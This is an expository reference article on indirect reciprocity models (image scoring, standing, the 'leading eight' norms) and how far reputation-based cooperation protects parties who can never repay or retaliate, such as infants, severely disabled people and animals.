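# Whether indirect reciprocity and reputation protect powerless third parties

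## How indirect reciprocity works and who counts as powerless

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation based on reputation. An agent helps someone who may never return the favour, other people learn of it, and they treat the helper better afterwards. Biologists and economists use the idea to explain why humans so often help people they do not expect to meet again, and some writers have made it the basis of morality. It also appeals to people who worry about the weak, because if onlookers reward kindness, it might not matter whether the recipient can give anything back. Infants, animals and people with severe disabilities could then have a protection they could never have bargained for, though whether they do depends largely on the onlookers.

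Suppose Bob spends a day mending Carol's roof. If Carol later spends a day mending Bob's, that is direct reciprocity. If Carol never returns the favour, but Alice, who saw Bob working, lends him a cart at harvest time, that is indirect reciprocity. Bob is the helper, Carol is the recipient and Alice is an observer, meaning anyone who learns what Bob did, by watching or by hearsay. The evolutionary biologist Richard Alexander made the same distinction in *Biology of Moral Systems* (1987): the helper expects a return from the recipient in direct reciprocity, and from somebody else in indirect reciprocity.

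Help can also be returned in other ways. Alexander mentioned a loop in which A helps B, B helps C and C helps A. The mathematician Karl Sigmund, in *The basis of morality* (2013), adds the habit of passing a favour on, as when a person walks through a door that a stranger is holding and then holds it for the next person. Both require the recipient to help someone, so the chain stops at B if B cannot. When the return comes through an observer instead, Carol has no part to play after Bob climbs down, so Alice could still lend the cart even if Carol were a newborn.

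Alexander's own illustrations complicate this hopeful reading. In one, A helps B, B does not help A, and C, an observer, refuses to help B because C expects nothing back. B may be a cheat, or may be a two-year-old who is unable to return the help. Alexander described observers as "interested audiences", people who constantly assess their neighbours as future partners from whom they hope to gain more than they lose. Such observers might well think better of Bob for helping Carol and still see no point in helping Carol themselves.

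### The donation game

The idea of indirect reciprocity is older than its mathematical models. Sigmund finds a version in Darwin, who thought that praise and blame strongly influenced how helpful people are. The biologist Robert Trivers raised the possibility of returns from third parties in 1971, in the paper that established reciprocity as an explanation of altruism. Alexander built a theory of morality on the idea, writing that "Moral systems are systems of indirect reciprocity." In 1989, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled loops of reciprocity and found that they sustain cooperation only when they are small, closed and long-lasting. Nowak and Sigmund (1998) provided the mathematical treatment of reciprocity through observers in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*.

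Their model is the donation game. It pairs members of a population at random and makes one of each pair the potential helper and the other the recipient. The helper can give the recipient a benefit *b* at a cost *c* to itself, where *b* > *c* > 0, or can refuse, in which case neither gets anything. Then new pairs form, and a player who was a recipient may now be a helper. In any single round a helper does better by refusing. But if everybody helps, a player who fills each role once gains *b* − *c*.

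Nowak and Sigmund set *b* at 1 and *c* at 0.1, and in their first simulation they drew 125 pairs per generation from a population of 100. Each player took part in 2.5 pairings on average, so the same two almost never met again and direct reciprocity could not operate. Helping survived because later helpers could consult a record of each recipient's past conduct, which Nowak and Sigmund called an image score.

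How much do the later helpers have to know? In a simplified version of the model, a helper knows the recipient's record with probability *q* and otherwise gives the recipient the benefit of the doubt. Take a population in which nearly everyone helps. A player who refuses saves *c* now, and loses *b* later only if the next helper happens to know about the refusal, so the expected loss is *qb*. Helping can therefore hold its ground only if *qb* > *c*, which is to say

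*q* > *c*/*b*.

With the numbers above, later helpers must know the record more than 10% of the time. The game must also last long enough for the loss to occur, but with full information, an average of about 1.2 rounds per generation is enough. Nowak and Sigmund pointed out that the first condition resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, with acquaintance in place of kinship. Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favors helping relatives when the degree of relatedness exceeds *c*/*b*.

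Group size matters for the same reason. When about ten randomly chosen players saw each act, they were about half of a population of 20 but only about a tenth of a population of 100. Over the long run, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the smaller population and only 18% of the larger one.

*The complexity of human cooperation under indirect reciprocity* (Santos, Pacheco and Santos, 2021) treats the donation game as the basis of most later models, so many of them share its assumptions. The most important one here is that players change roles. When Bob helps Carol, she cannot repay him because they will not meet again, yet helping survives, which is encouraging. But Carol, like every other recipient, will soon be in a position to help somebody else. The standard game includes nobody who only ever receives help, so its results do not automatically extend to such a person.

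### Four abilities

From here on, a powerless party is one that can neither repay help nor retaliate for harm, now or later. Protection also depends on whether a party can tell others about an injury and whether it might gain power later. Telling others does nothing by itself, but reputation cannot work on acts that nobody hears about. The definition excludes parties that might gain power later, which separates some cases that look alike today.

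| | Repay help | Retaliate for harm | Inform others | Gain power later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant | No | No | Barely: cries, visible injuries | Yes, on growing up |
| Adult with a severe, permanent disability | Not in the cases at issue | Not in the cases at issue | Anything from full testimony to none | Unlikely |
| Animal | Sometimes, as a guard dog does | A bite or a kick at most | Only through visible signs | No |
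| Distant stranger | Only if the two ever meet | Hardly ever | Yes, if someone within reach listens | Possibly |

Many disabled adults can do everything the table lists. The row covers only those who cannot contribute or defend themselves and never will be able to. They are the clearest human case of powerlessness, and most animals are in a similar position.

Infants are not strictly powerless, because they grow up, and parents who expect to grow old near their children have some reason to treat them well. But this protection is patchy. It does little to restrain a passing stranger, who will be gone by the time the child is strong, and it deters the worst treatment least, because an infant who dies of neglect never grows strong.

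Infants also fall outside a familiar insurance argument for protecting the powerless. Alexander quotes Strong's 1984 discussion of why doctors should put their patients first. For patients who cannot decide for themselves, part of the answer is that any of us might become such a patient one day, so we all gain from the rule. Strong saw that this argument does not cover newborns, since nobody will be a newborn again. Nor does it cover people disabled from birth or animals, since a healthy adult cannot become either.

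The stranger is weak only because of distance. Here the problem is more with the observers, who usually belong to the agent's own group. In *A Biological Interpretation of Moral Systems*, Alexander suggested that morality may have arisen to bind groups together against other groups. If so, the people whose opinion the agent cares about may not mind what he does to foreigners, or may even approve of it.

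### Hume's creatures and Gauthier's remark

David Hume discussed this problem long before anyone modelled it. In *Of Justice*, a section of his 1751 enquiry into morals, he imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment, however much we provoked them. He concluded that we would not, properly speaking, owe them justice, and that they could hold no property against us. He argued that justice exists because it is useful to those who observe it, and that the strong would gain nothing by restraining themselves towards these creatures. He thought humans are plainly in this position with regard to animals.

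The creatures in this story are useful to others, because they have possessions, which they must give up on demand, and they obey orders. But they cannot hit back. In a later version of the problem, the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf counts people as vulnerable when they cannot contribute to what a society produces by cooperating, as Sugden (2019) reports in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*. A powerless party has nothing to offer and also cannot threaten anyone.

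David Gauthier was a contractarian, meaning he held that moral rules get their force from an agreement that benefits everyone party to it. In a 1986 passage that Sugden quotes, he conceded that animals, the unborn and people with congenital disabilities fall outside "a morality tied to mutuality". They fall outside because the others have no need to offer them anything in return for their cooperation. Their inability to sign an agreement is not the reason, because the agreement in theories like Gauthier's is purely hypothetical and requires no express consent, as Eggers points out in *Applied ethics*.

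Hume wrote that the laws of humanity would still bind us to give the creatures "gentle usage", but that our compassion and kindness would be the only check on our will. Sugden, who relies on Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, takes a good deal of comfort from this. In the *Treatise*, a father's duty to care for his children and a rich man's duty to relieve people in need are both duties of humanity. Sugden sees no sign that Hume thought either was weaker than the duty to repay a debt, though they arise from different feelings. But Hume's next paragraph gives a historical example in which this check failed. Europeans, he observed, had persuaded themselves that they stood in the same unequal relation to the native peoples of America, and had thrown off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity".

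Hume's argument leaves out indirect reciprocity. He says that no inconvenience ever results from using such power over the creatures, which follows if the strong and the creatures are the only parties. But if an observer dislikes cruelty and the strong want to keep that observer's goodwill, cruelty does inconvenience the strong, even though the creatures are as weak as before.

### When reputation gives a reason

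The price can be put in a single line. Reputation gives a self-interested agent a reason to treat a powerless party well when

(chance that someone observes the act) × (chance that the observer acts on it) × (observer's leverage) > cost to the agent.

The inequality is a bookkeeping device for this reference, not a published theorem. Leverage is what the observer can give to or withhold from the agent, measured as the difference in the agent's outcome between good and bad treatment. When the agent refrains from harm, the cost is what it would have gained by doing the harm. If the recipient had some power, the chance of repayment or revenge would add to the left-hand side. For a powerless recipient those terms are zero, so the left-hand side depends entirely on observers. The condition for stable helping in the donation game has the same form if *q* is the chance of knowing, every informed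 player acts on the knowledge, and the leverage is *b*.

If Carol in the roof example is now bedridden and will never be able to do anything for Bob, a selfish Bob will mend her roof only if he expects enough reward from the neighbours. Bob values the day's work at 10 units and the loan of the cart at 60. There is a 50% chance that a neighbour notices the repair and a 40% chance that a neighbour who notices rewards him with the loan. His expected reward is 0.5 × 0.4 × 60 = 12, which is more than 10, so he mends the roof. If the job takes two days, he values the work at 20 and leaves the roof to leak. The calculation doesn't include the benefit to Carol. Even if the repair saved her from pneumonia, Bob's decision would be the same unless the neighbours took it more seriously for that reason.

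Alexander predicted that in large societies where people are always looking for good partners, they would generally be willing to help "whomever may be needy", because a reputation for kindness attracts partners and people harshly judge those who refuse small kindnesses. This is probably the most hopeful idea in his book for the powerless, but he expected such help only when it required relatively little sacrifice. That would include giving directions to a lost child, but probably not years of nursing, unless the nurse's standing in the community is worth a great deal. And if observers have no leverage over the potential helper, they create no reputational incentive to help, however closely they watch.

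The inequality describes an incentive, and some people are kind without one. Sugden recalls Hume's "sensible knave", who generally keeps the rules but breaks them whenever doing so benefits him and does no noticeable damage. The inequality fully explains when the knave will be kind. But a person with a settled disposition to be kind will mend someone's roof even when nobody is watching and the owner will never find out who did it. Alexander distinguished people who help others when potential reciprocators are present from people who also help strangers when none are. He guessed that we would mostly call the second group moral and have doubts about the first.

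Reputation may have helped to produce the disposition, through evolution or upbringing, and Alexander thought that people need not be conscious of weighing the gains and losses behind it. He described conscience as the voice that tells us how far we can serve our own interests without running intolerable risks, and he considered help that never benefits the helper or the helper's relatives an evolutionary mistake. The experiments that Sigmund summarises suggest that some helping depends on an audience and some does not. Willingness to help often more than doubles when players know that others will hear of their decision, which means that more than half of the helping in those cases depended on the audience.

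## Image scoring when the recipient can never help anyone

In Nowak and Sigmund's 1998 model, players check a recipient's record before deciding whether to help. Every player is able to help, so a bad record always means the recipient was unwilling. If the population also includes someone like Carol, who is bedridden, a bad record may only mean the recipient was unable to help, and an image score does not distinguish the two. How much this hurts Carol depends on some details of the model.

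### Scores, thresholds and generations

Every player starts with an image score of 0. The score rises by one each time the player helps and falls by one each time the player refuses, while receiving help leaves it unchanged. Each player also inherits a threshold, *k*, and helps only recipients whose score is at least *k*. In the first simulation, scores ran from −5 to +5 and thresholds from −5 to +6, so a player with *k* = −5 helped everybody and a player with *k* = +6, a defector, helped nobody. Players with thresholds between these two are discriminators. For example, a player with *k* = 0 helps newcomers and anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused.

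At the end of each generation, players leave offspring in proportion to their total payoffs. Offspring inherit their parent's threshold but start with a score of 0. Nowak and Sigmund began with a random mix of thresholds. By generation 20 most players had a threshold of −4, −1 or 0, by generation 150 nearly all had 0, and by generation 166 all did. Zero is the strictest threshold that still lets a newcomer receive help. Once everybody has it, everybody helps, because nobody's score drops below 0.

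This result did not hold when one child in a thousand took a random threshold instead of its parent's. The population then cycled endlessly between cooperation and defection. When everyone has a good score, players with *k* = 0 and *k* = −5 behave identically and earn the same, so their relative numbers drift at random. Eventually the drift produces many unconditional helpers. Defectors exploit them and multiply, until strict discriminators recover and drive the defectors out. In runs without unconditional helpers, cooperation lasted much longer. This is bad for Carol, because the players who would help her whatever her record are the ones whose spread allows defectors to multiply.

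### How much observers must know

Nowak and Sigmund derived the condition *q* > *c*/*b* by adding up lifetime payoffs in a simplified model with two scores. Here *q* is the chance that a helper knows the recipient's score. A player has a good score if it helped the last time it had the chance, and a bad score if it refused. In each round a player is equally likely to be a helper or a recipient.

Put a single defector into a population of discriminators. It is in the helper's role half the time and saves *c* whenever it is, so it gains *c*/2 per round on its neighbours. It loses *b* when three things coincide: it is the recipient, it has already refused someone, and the helper knows about the refusal. By round *n* the chance that it has already refused someone is 1 − 1/2^(*n*−1). Its expected loss in that round is therefore

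(*b*/2) × *q* × (1 − 1/2^(*n*−1)).

The last factor is 0 in the first round, 1/2 in the second and 3/4 in the third, then approaches 1. The loss per round therefore never exceeds *qb*/2, while the saving is always *c*/2, so discriminators cannot resist defectors unless *qb* > *c*. They also need enough rounds to make up for the early ones, when the defector has not yet revealed itself. If each round has the same chance of being followed by another, the average number of rounds must exceed (*qb* + *c*)/(*qb* − *c*).

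| Chance *q* of knowing the score | Rounds needed if helping costs a tenth of the benefit | Rounds needed if helping costs half of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | No number is enough |
| 0.2 | 3 | No number is enough |
| 0.11 | 21 | No number is enough |

These figures assume that everyone except the defector discriminates. If only a share *z* of the population does, and the rest help unconditionally, fewer players penalise the defector, and the condition for a long game becomes *qz* > *c*/*b*. For example, if helpers know half of the scores and helping costs a tenth of the benefit, more than a fifth of the population must discriminate.

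### Bob's score and Carol's score

Now let Carol join the population. Chance sometimes puts her in the helper's role, she can do nothing, and observers record a refusal.

If Bob helps Carol, his score goes up by one, just as it would if he helped the fittest person in the village, because the score doesn't depend on whom he helps. Anyone who later checks his score will be more willing to help him.

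Carol's own score is −1 after her first turn as helper, and from then on every player with a threshold of 0 who knows her score refuses to help her. After five turns, she is at the bottom of the scale with the lifelong defectors. Bob earns credit for helping her, but this doesn't protect her, because the discriminators who would reward him also refuse to help her.

If nobody ever expected Carol to help, her score would stay at 0, and players with a threshold of 0 would keep helping her as they would a newcomer. Communities do something like this for infants. But the model assigns roles at random, so Carol is sometimes expected to help. Even if she weren't, players with a threshold of 1 would refuse her because they help only those who have done at least one good deed.

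Carol loses as much help as a defector does, because they behave the same way. In a long game, the potential helpers who refuse her are those who both discriminate and know her score, a share *qz* of the total. Cooperation can resist defectors only if *qz* is greater than *c*/*b*, so when it does, Carol loses more than a fraction *c*/*b* of the help she would otherwise get. If the cost of helping is a tenth of the benefit, she loses more than 10% of that help, which may be tolerable. If the cost is half the benefit, she loses more than half. Reducing her penalty below *c*/*b* would also reduce it for people who can help but refuse, and it would then be too small to deter them.

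Refusing Carol can also lead to refusals of other people. A discriminator who turns her down gets a bad score, and other discriminators may then refuse him. Nowak and Sigmund showed that when everybody knows everybody's latest act, the share of players with a good score approaches, in the long run, the number of unconditional helpers divided by the number of players who do not discriminate (those who always help plus those who never do). If 10% of the population are like Carol, 30% help unconditionally and 60% discriminate, 75% of players end up with a good score. With 10% unconditional helpers and 80% discriminators, the figure drops to 50%. With no unconditional helpers it drops to zero, even though the other 90% of the population are able to help and would help anyone with a good score.

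### Agents that watch their own score

Bob may help Carol because he notices that refusing her damages his own score. Nowak and Sigmund tried two kinds of strategy that consider the helper's score as well as the recipient's. In the first, a player helps only if the recipient's score is high enough and the player's own score is below some ceiling, since a player with a good name gains little by improving it. In the second, a player helps if the recipient's score is high enough or the player's own score is low, so a player with a poor score will help anybody to repair it.

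The first family of strategies is no use to Carol, because her score is below 0. When everyone knew every score, the most common strategy in this family was to help recipients with a score of at least 0, and only while the player's own score was below 1. When each act had only a few witnesses, the usual limit on the player's own score rose from 1 to 4, because players had to help more often to be reasonably sure that the next potential helper had seen them do it. The threshold for recipients stayed at 0.

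In the second family, players whose own score is low will help her. This family also cooperated more, in 70% of interactions with full information and 80% with partial information, compared with 55% and 57% in the first. But because its members discriminated less, defectors did well, and the most common single strategy in these runs was to refuse everyone.

Nowak and Sigmund also simulated players who consider only their own scores and ignore the recipient's. Carol's score would then no longer be an obstacle to helping her, but cooperation fell below 0.1%. A good score benefits Bob only if other people check it before they help him. If nobody checks, he has no reason to keep his score up, and Carol's leaking roof goes unrepaired. Bob therefore has a selfish reason to help Carol only in a population where many players refuse to help people with scores like hers.

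Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, regards some of this attention to one's own score as an artefact of adding scores up over a lifetime. A player with a score of +3 can turn Carol down and still have +2, which is well above everyone's threshold. In Roberts's own model only the latest act counts, so anyone who refuses Carol gets a bad score, whatever their earlier record. That would help her, because when scores accumulate, her help comes mainly from people whose reputation is in danger.

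### Phenotypic defectors

Lotem, Fishman and Stone (1999), in *Evolution of cooperation between individuals*, included people like Carol in the model as "phenotypic defectors", individuals who are too young, sick or disabled to help, whatever strategy they have inherited. Lotem and colleagues found that such individuals stabilise cooperation, although one might expect them to be a burden on it.

Drift causes the cycles. When everyone has a good score, discriminators have no one to refuse, so they do no better than unconditional helpers and can disappear by chance. Phenotypic defectors prevent this by always giving discriminators someone to refuse. Unconditional helpers lose *c* each time they help a phenotypic defector, while discriminators avoid that loss. Selection then works against unconditional helping as well as defection, and discriminators remain common enough to keep out defectors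 who could help but don't.

Nowak and Sigmund had already found a similar effect with ordinary defectors. In a version of their model with two rounds per generation, where a helper loses a tenth of what the recipient gains, defectors fail at once if more than 20% of the population discriminate. If less than about 11% do, defectors take over. Between those levels, defectors spread for a while by exploiting unconditional helpers, then die out and leave a larger share of discriminators behind. Cooperation is therefore safer if defectors appear often, because each failed invasion raises the share of discriminators before drift has reduced it too far. A minority that cannot help also keeps that share up, and does so permanently.

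Roberts repeated the simulation with 10,000 agents in groups of 100, setting the benefit of help at only twice its cost. Without phenotypic defectors, cooperation averaged about 52%, but the population swung violently between cooperation and defection. When Roberts made a random 10% of each generation unable to help, cooperation stabilized at a moderately high level. Unconditional helpers persisted alongside discriminators with a threshold of 0. This matters to agents who cannot help, because only unconditional helpers will help them once their scores are known.

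So in these models, refusing some people makes cooperation among the able more secure. Roberts's simulations assign inability at random, regardless of inherited strategy, so some of the agents whom discriminators refuse would have been discriminators themselves if they had been able to help. The strategy can still succeed because selection depends on how its carriers do on average, and the able ones gain more than the unable ones lose.

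Sherratt and Roberts found the same stabilising effect in direct reciprocity in 2001. Players who return favours can drift into helping unconditionally when everyone around them cooperates, and a supply of partners who cannot reciprocate keeps them selective. Those partners are somewhat better off under direct reciprocity than under image scoring. A player who relies on personal experience has to help Carol at least once to learn that she won't return the favour, so she can expect one favour from each new acquaintance. With image scoring, people know her record before they meet her. But in direct reciprocity, nobody gets credit from third parties for helping her.

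In all of these models, chance decides who asks whom for help. Roberts also let agents search their group for a recipient with a positive score. Cooperation rose to 96%, and the average score of those who received help rose from −0.13 to 0.92, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average of −0.13 means that helpers paired at random were hardly selective, so people with bad scores received a good deal of help. Helpers who could choose gave almost all of their help to proven helpers. This is close to ideal for people who are able to help, but probably the worst arrangement for Carol, because helpers can pass her over without having to refuse her. When Roberts combined free choice with a 10% share of phenotypic defectors, cooperation was 81%, out of a possible 90%.

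Poverty can have the same effect as disability. Martinez-Vaquero (2023), in *Inequality leads to the evolution of intolerance in reputation-based populations*, models a lack of resources as a share of attempts to help that fail. Observers judge what people did, so a poor group gets a worse reputation than a rich one with the same intentions. In some cases, members of a poor minority put wealthy people who discriminate against them ahead of their own group. The model's assessment norms are more refined than image scoring and excuse some refusals to help people with bad reputations, but they do not excuse someone for failing to help because they had nothing to give.

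### The dispute over stability

All this matters only if image scoring can sustain cooperation, which many theorists doubted. Leimar and Hammerstein argued in 2001 that it can do so only if random drift is strong or helping reduces the helper's fitness very little. A discriminator who refuses to help someone with a bad score damages its own score and may go without help in the next round, so they questioned why selection would favour a player who harms itself to punish others.

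The problem gets worse when players sometimes fail to help without meaning to, for instance because they lack the resources. Panchanathan and Boyd showed in 2003 that defectors can then invade a mixture of discriminators and unconditional helpers, as Brandt and Sigmund (2005) recount in *Indirect Reciprocity, Image-Scoring and Moral Hazard*. Fishman replied that the mixture can hold out if everyone plays the same number of rounds. Brandt and Sigmund thought it more realistic that players join one by one at random times. They found that defectors then do as well as discriminators and unconditional helpers whenever those two do equally well, a result even less favourable to image scoring.

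A discriminator who refuses to help Carol saves *c* now but loses about *qzb* the next time they need help. When discriminators are scarce, the saving is larger than the loss and they gain on the unconditional helpers, but when they are common, the loss is larger and they decline. Their share therefore settles at *z* = *c*/(*qb*), where the saving equals the loss. This is also the smallest share that can keep defectors out, so any chance drop below it lets defectors invade.

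This casts some doubt on the stabilising effect of phenotypic defectors, since the same arithmetic seems to apply whether everybody fails occasionally or a few people fail every time. Yet Roberts's simulations did stabilise. They differ from Brandt and Sigmund's equations in several ways, including a separate score for newcomers and a population divided into islands, and it isn't obvious which difference explains the result. It is plausible that a minority who can't help makes cooperation safer, but the effect may depend on such details.

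Brandt and Sigmund went on to show that image scoring can keep out defectors if the model also assumes that people get to know more of their neighbours as they grow older. An ageing discriminator then recognises more bad scores and refuses help more often. In each round it gains by not helping those it refuses, but it loses help because of its refusals in the previous round, which were fewer. This small advantage raises the share of discriminators at which the population settles. Suppose that a helper loses a tenth of what the recipient gains, and that players know 50% of scores on average in the current round and knew 40% in the round before. Defectors can invade if less than 20% of the population discriminate, but the mixture now settles safely above that, at 25%. The players must usually live for several rounds, and a population that starts with too few discriminators still collapses into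 defection.

Finer scores may also help. According to *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, when observers have incomplete information, a graded record can keep cooperation stable where simply labeling people good or bad cannot. A graded record helps people who fail occasionally, but it would do less for someone who fails every time, because her score keeps falling however fine the scale is.

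In Brandt and Sigmund's stable mixture, Carol's chance of being refused depends heavily on how much a helper gives up relative to the recipient's benefit. With the figures above, a quarter of the population discriminate and know her score half of the time, so about one potential helper in eight refuses her. If helpers gave up three tenths of the benefit instead of one tenth, 75% of the population would have to discriminate, and more than a third of potential helpers would refuse. Brandt and Sigmund observed that, under their assumption, people should become less generous with age. Carol would therefore have the best chance of getting help from young people, who are less likely to have heard about her.

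## Norms that judge a refusal by who was refused

Image scoring penalises discriminators for refusing to help defectors, even though those refusals keep defectors out. Theorists have mostly dealt with this by having observers consider whom a player refused. This works well for people who are able to help, but how it works for Carol depends on the label she has when Bob walks past her house.

### Standing

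The economist Robert Sugden described such a rule in 1986, twelve years before Nowak and Sigmund's model. Everyone starts in good standing. Players lose it if they refuse to help a recipient in good standing, but not if they refuse one in bad standing. Players who have lost it can regain it by helping.

Suppose Dave, who is able to help, refuses to help Alice, and the next day Bob refuses to help Dave. Observers who keep image scores mark both men down, while those who go by standing blame only Dave. Judging by standing meets the objection that Leimar and Hammerstein (2001) raised against image scoring in *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, because Bob is spared helping Dave and still keeps his good name.

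Standing also keeps cooperation stable despite the accidental failures to help that undermine image scoring, as Panchanathan and Boyd showed in their 2003 paper, *A tale of two defectors*. A helper who fails by mistake goes without help for a while, but others don't lose their good standing by refusing him, and he regains his own the next time he helps someone.

To judge Bob under these norms, observers must know both what he did and what standing Dave had at the time. To judge Carol fairly, they would also need to know whether she was able to help, but the standard norms don't include this.

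### The leading eight

In 2004 Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched systematically for norms that sustain cooperation. In their model, an observer labels a potential helper good or bad based on whether they helped, the recipient's label and the potential helper's previous label. These three factors give eight possible cases, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible assessment norms. An action rule determines whether a player helps, given both players' labels, and there are 16 such rules. Of the 4,096 combinations of norm and rule, eight keep nearly everyone cooperating and leave no player able to gain by acting differently.

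*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) lists what these "leading eight" norms have in common. An agent who helps a good recipient is labelled good, even if the agent was labelled bad before, and an agent who refuses a good recipient is labelled bad. A good agent who refuses a bad recipient stays good. The eight differ only in the remaining cases, all of which involve a bad recipient.

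| Norm | Good agent helps a bad recipient | Bad agent helps a bad recipient | Bad agent refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, Standing | Good | Good | Bad |
| L2, Consistent Standing | Bad | Good | Bad |
| L3, Simple Standing | Good | Good | Good |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good |
| L6, Stern Judging | Bad | Bad | Good |
| L7, Staying | Good | Bad | Bad |
| L8, Judging | Bad | Bad | Bad |

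The entries are the labels observers give the agent afterwards. Under L1 and L2, agents with bad labels help bad recipients to restore their own reputations. Under the other six norms, everybody refuses to help bad recipients.

A good label is worth about *b*. In each round, a player is equally likely to be a helper or a recipient, so a player is a recipient once, on average, between turns as helper. If Bob refuses a good recipient, he saves *c* but has a bad label until his next turn as helper, and so misses one benefit *b* on average. Since *b* is greater than *c* by definition, refusing a good recipient always lowers Bob's average payoff when nearly everyone else is good and everyone knows everyone's label.

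The public label is a strong assumption. In *Evolutionary stability and resistance to cheating in an indirect reciprocity model*, Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta (2013) let each player form a private opinion, though everyone still saw every act. The same eight strategies had the highest payoffs among the stable ones, and every stable strategy they found treated refusing to help a good recipient as bad. When some acts went unseen, cheating could again be advantageous unless the chance of discovery was high enough, much as in Nowak and Sigmund's model.

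Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta also noticed that swapping "good" and "bad" throughout an assessment norm leaves the results unchanged. In these models a good party is one that others help, whether or not it is virtuous or useful, so the mathematics allows observers to label Carol good and keep that label.

### Carol's label

If Carol's label is good, all eight norms protect her, even though she will never help anyone in return. Bob values the day's work on her roof at 10 and a neighbour's later help at 60, so he mends the roof rather than lose his own good label.

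If her label is bad, Bob loses nothing by letting the roof leak. If he mends it anyway, he loses 10. Under L1, L3, L4 and L7 that is his only loss. Under L2, L5, L6 and L8 he also gets a bad label, which loses him about another 60, so a selfish Bob avoids her under these four norms.

Carol's label can be worked out from the published table, although the calculation below is this reference's own. Suppose observers count inability to help as refusal and make no mistakes, and a share *g* of the population has a good label. Whenever chance puts Carol in the helper's role, she does nothing. With probability *g* the recipient has a good label, and Carol's label becomes bad.

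The recipient is bad with probability 1 − *g*. Under L3, L4, L5 and L6, anyone who refuses a bad recipient gets a good label. Carol therefore gets one when she fails to help a bad recipient, because observers mistake her failure for a deliberate refusal. Her label depends only on the last person she failed to help, so it is good a share 1 − *g* of the time, or 5% of the time if 95% of the population is good.

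Under L1, L2, L7 and L8, a bad agent who refuses a bad recipient stays bad. Carol becomes bad the first time she fails to help a good recipient, which takes 1.05 turns on average. She could then recover only by helping someone, which she can't do, so she stays bad.

The help Carol receives doesn't quite follow that division. Suppose she is the only person who cannot help, and the bad 5% are people who can help but slipped up.

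- Under L3 to L6, everyone helps her during the 5% of the time when she is good, and nobody does otherwise.
- Under L1 and L2 she is always bad, but the 5% of people who are trying to restore their own names will help her. She ends up with the same 5%. If the people with bad labels are unable to help, as she is, she gets nothing.
- Under L7 and L8 she gets nothing in any case.

Carol seems to fare better under image scoring. In the stable mixture that Brandt and Sigmund described, where a helper gives up a tenth of what the recipient gains, only about one potential helper in eight refused her. That population included many unconditional helpers, who are absent when everyone follows one of the leading eight.

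Able people fare better under the leading eight than under image scoring, which could leave nobody with a good score once some people were unable to help. The leading eight stop the damage from spreading beyond someone like Carol by letting able people refuse her and stay good. If 10% of the population cannot help, the good share *g* under L3 to L6 consists of the able 90% plus the unable people whose most recent refusal was of someone bad, so *g* = 0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − *g*), or about 91%.

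Real observers seem to be milder than *Stern Judging*, which credits refusing a bad recipient as much as helping a good one. In *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (2020), Japanese participants rated people who helped or refused recipients with good and bad reputations. They judged refusing a bad recipient to be neither justified nor unjustified.

A larger Japanese study, led by Hitoshi Yamamoto and published in 2026, supports the same conclusion. According to Naked Science's *Люди не одобрили отказ от сотрудничества даже с человеком с плохой репутацией*, more than 2,500 volunteers judged scenarios in which someone asked a neighbour or colleague for a favour. They generally approved of granting it, even if the person asking had a bad reputation and had previously refused to help the volunteer. When both were true, volunteers neither approved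 nor disapproved of a refusal.

If people behave as these volunteers judged, Bob gains some credit by helping Carol even when her label is bad. The credit may be small, and the volunteers gave up nothing by approving of a fictional neighbour. But the evidence is against the four norms that punish people for helping her.

### Excusing inability

If observers excuse Carol when she couldn't have helped, she keeps the good label that every newcomer starts with. Refusing her then hurts Bob as much as refusing anyone else, and the help she can expect rises from 5% or less to all that able people can give. A rule granting permanent good standing to people who cannot contribute would have the same effect.

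This is surprisingly cheap. Suppose a share *d* of the population is unable to help. A good label is then worth (1 − *d*)*b* instead of *b*, because some of the people Bob might later turn to can do nothing for him. Able people still do best by helping as long as

(1 − *d*)*b* > *c*.

With 10% of the population unable to help, the benefit of a favour has to exceed its cost by only about 11%. Each able person's cost per turn as helper is higher by *dc*, a tenth of the cost of one favour, than in a population that always refuses the unable.

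Some people who can help will pretend they can't. If observers wrongly excuse a fraction *f* of refusals by able people, a refusal brings them a bad label only 1 − *f* of the time, and the condition becomes (1 − *f*)(1 − *d*)*b* > *c*. If 10% of people are unable to help and being helped is worth ten times what the helper gives up, observers could believe 88% of false excuses before pretending became worthwhile. If being helped is worth only twice what the helper gives up, they could believe 44%. Observers therefore need to be better at spotting pretenders when helpers give up more relative to the benefit. Chronic pain and poverty are easier to fake than infancy, and people who really suffer from them are more likely to be disbelieved.

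For observers who can't tell who is able to help, forgiving more is a poor substitute for excusing inability. Glaubitz and Fu (2024), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, modelled observers who sometimes update the recipient's label instead of the helper's. Let *u* be the share of updates that concern the helper. Under the norms they call forgiving, a bad recipient becomes good when a good agent refuses to help. Someone who never helps, such as Carol, is then good a share 1 − *u* of the time. But defectors receive the same leniency, and cooperation survives only if *b*/*c* > 1/*u*. To keep Carol's label good 90% of the time, the benefit of help would have to be more than ten times its cost. Excusing inability keeps her label good all the time and requires a ratio of 1.11.

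Glynatsi and colleagues found norms that go further and give every rare strategy the same payoff. Under such a norm, Carol would do as well as anyone, and an able person would gain nothing by helping her.

Observers may also disagree about Carol's excuse. Suppose a share *x* of them accept it and consider her good, while the rest consider her bad. Under L1, L3, L4 and L7, everyone approves if Bob helps her and a share *x* disapproves if he refuses, so Bob does better by helping when *xb* > *c*. A small minority can be enough to protect her under these norms. If the benefit is ten times the cost, just over 10% of observers must accept the excuse. Under L2, L5, L6 and L8, the observers who consider her bad disapprove when Bob helps, which partly offsets the others' disapproval of a refusal. Bob then does better by helping only when (2*x* − 1)*b* > *c*, so she always needs a majority, and at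 the same benefit more than 55% must accept the excuse. If the benefit is only twice the cost, the two thresholds are 50% and 75%.

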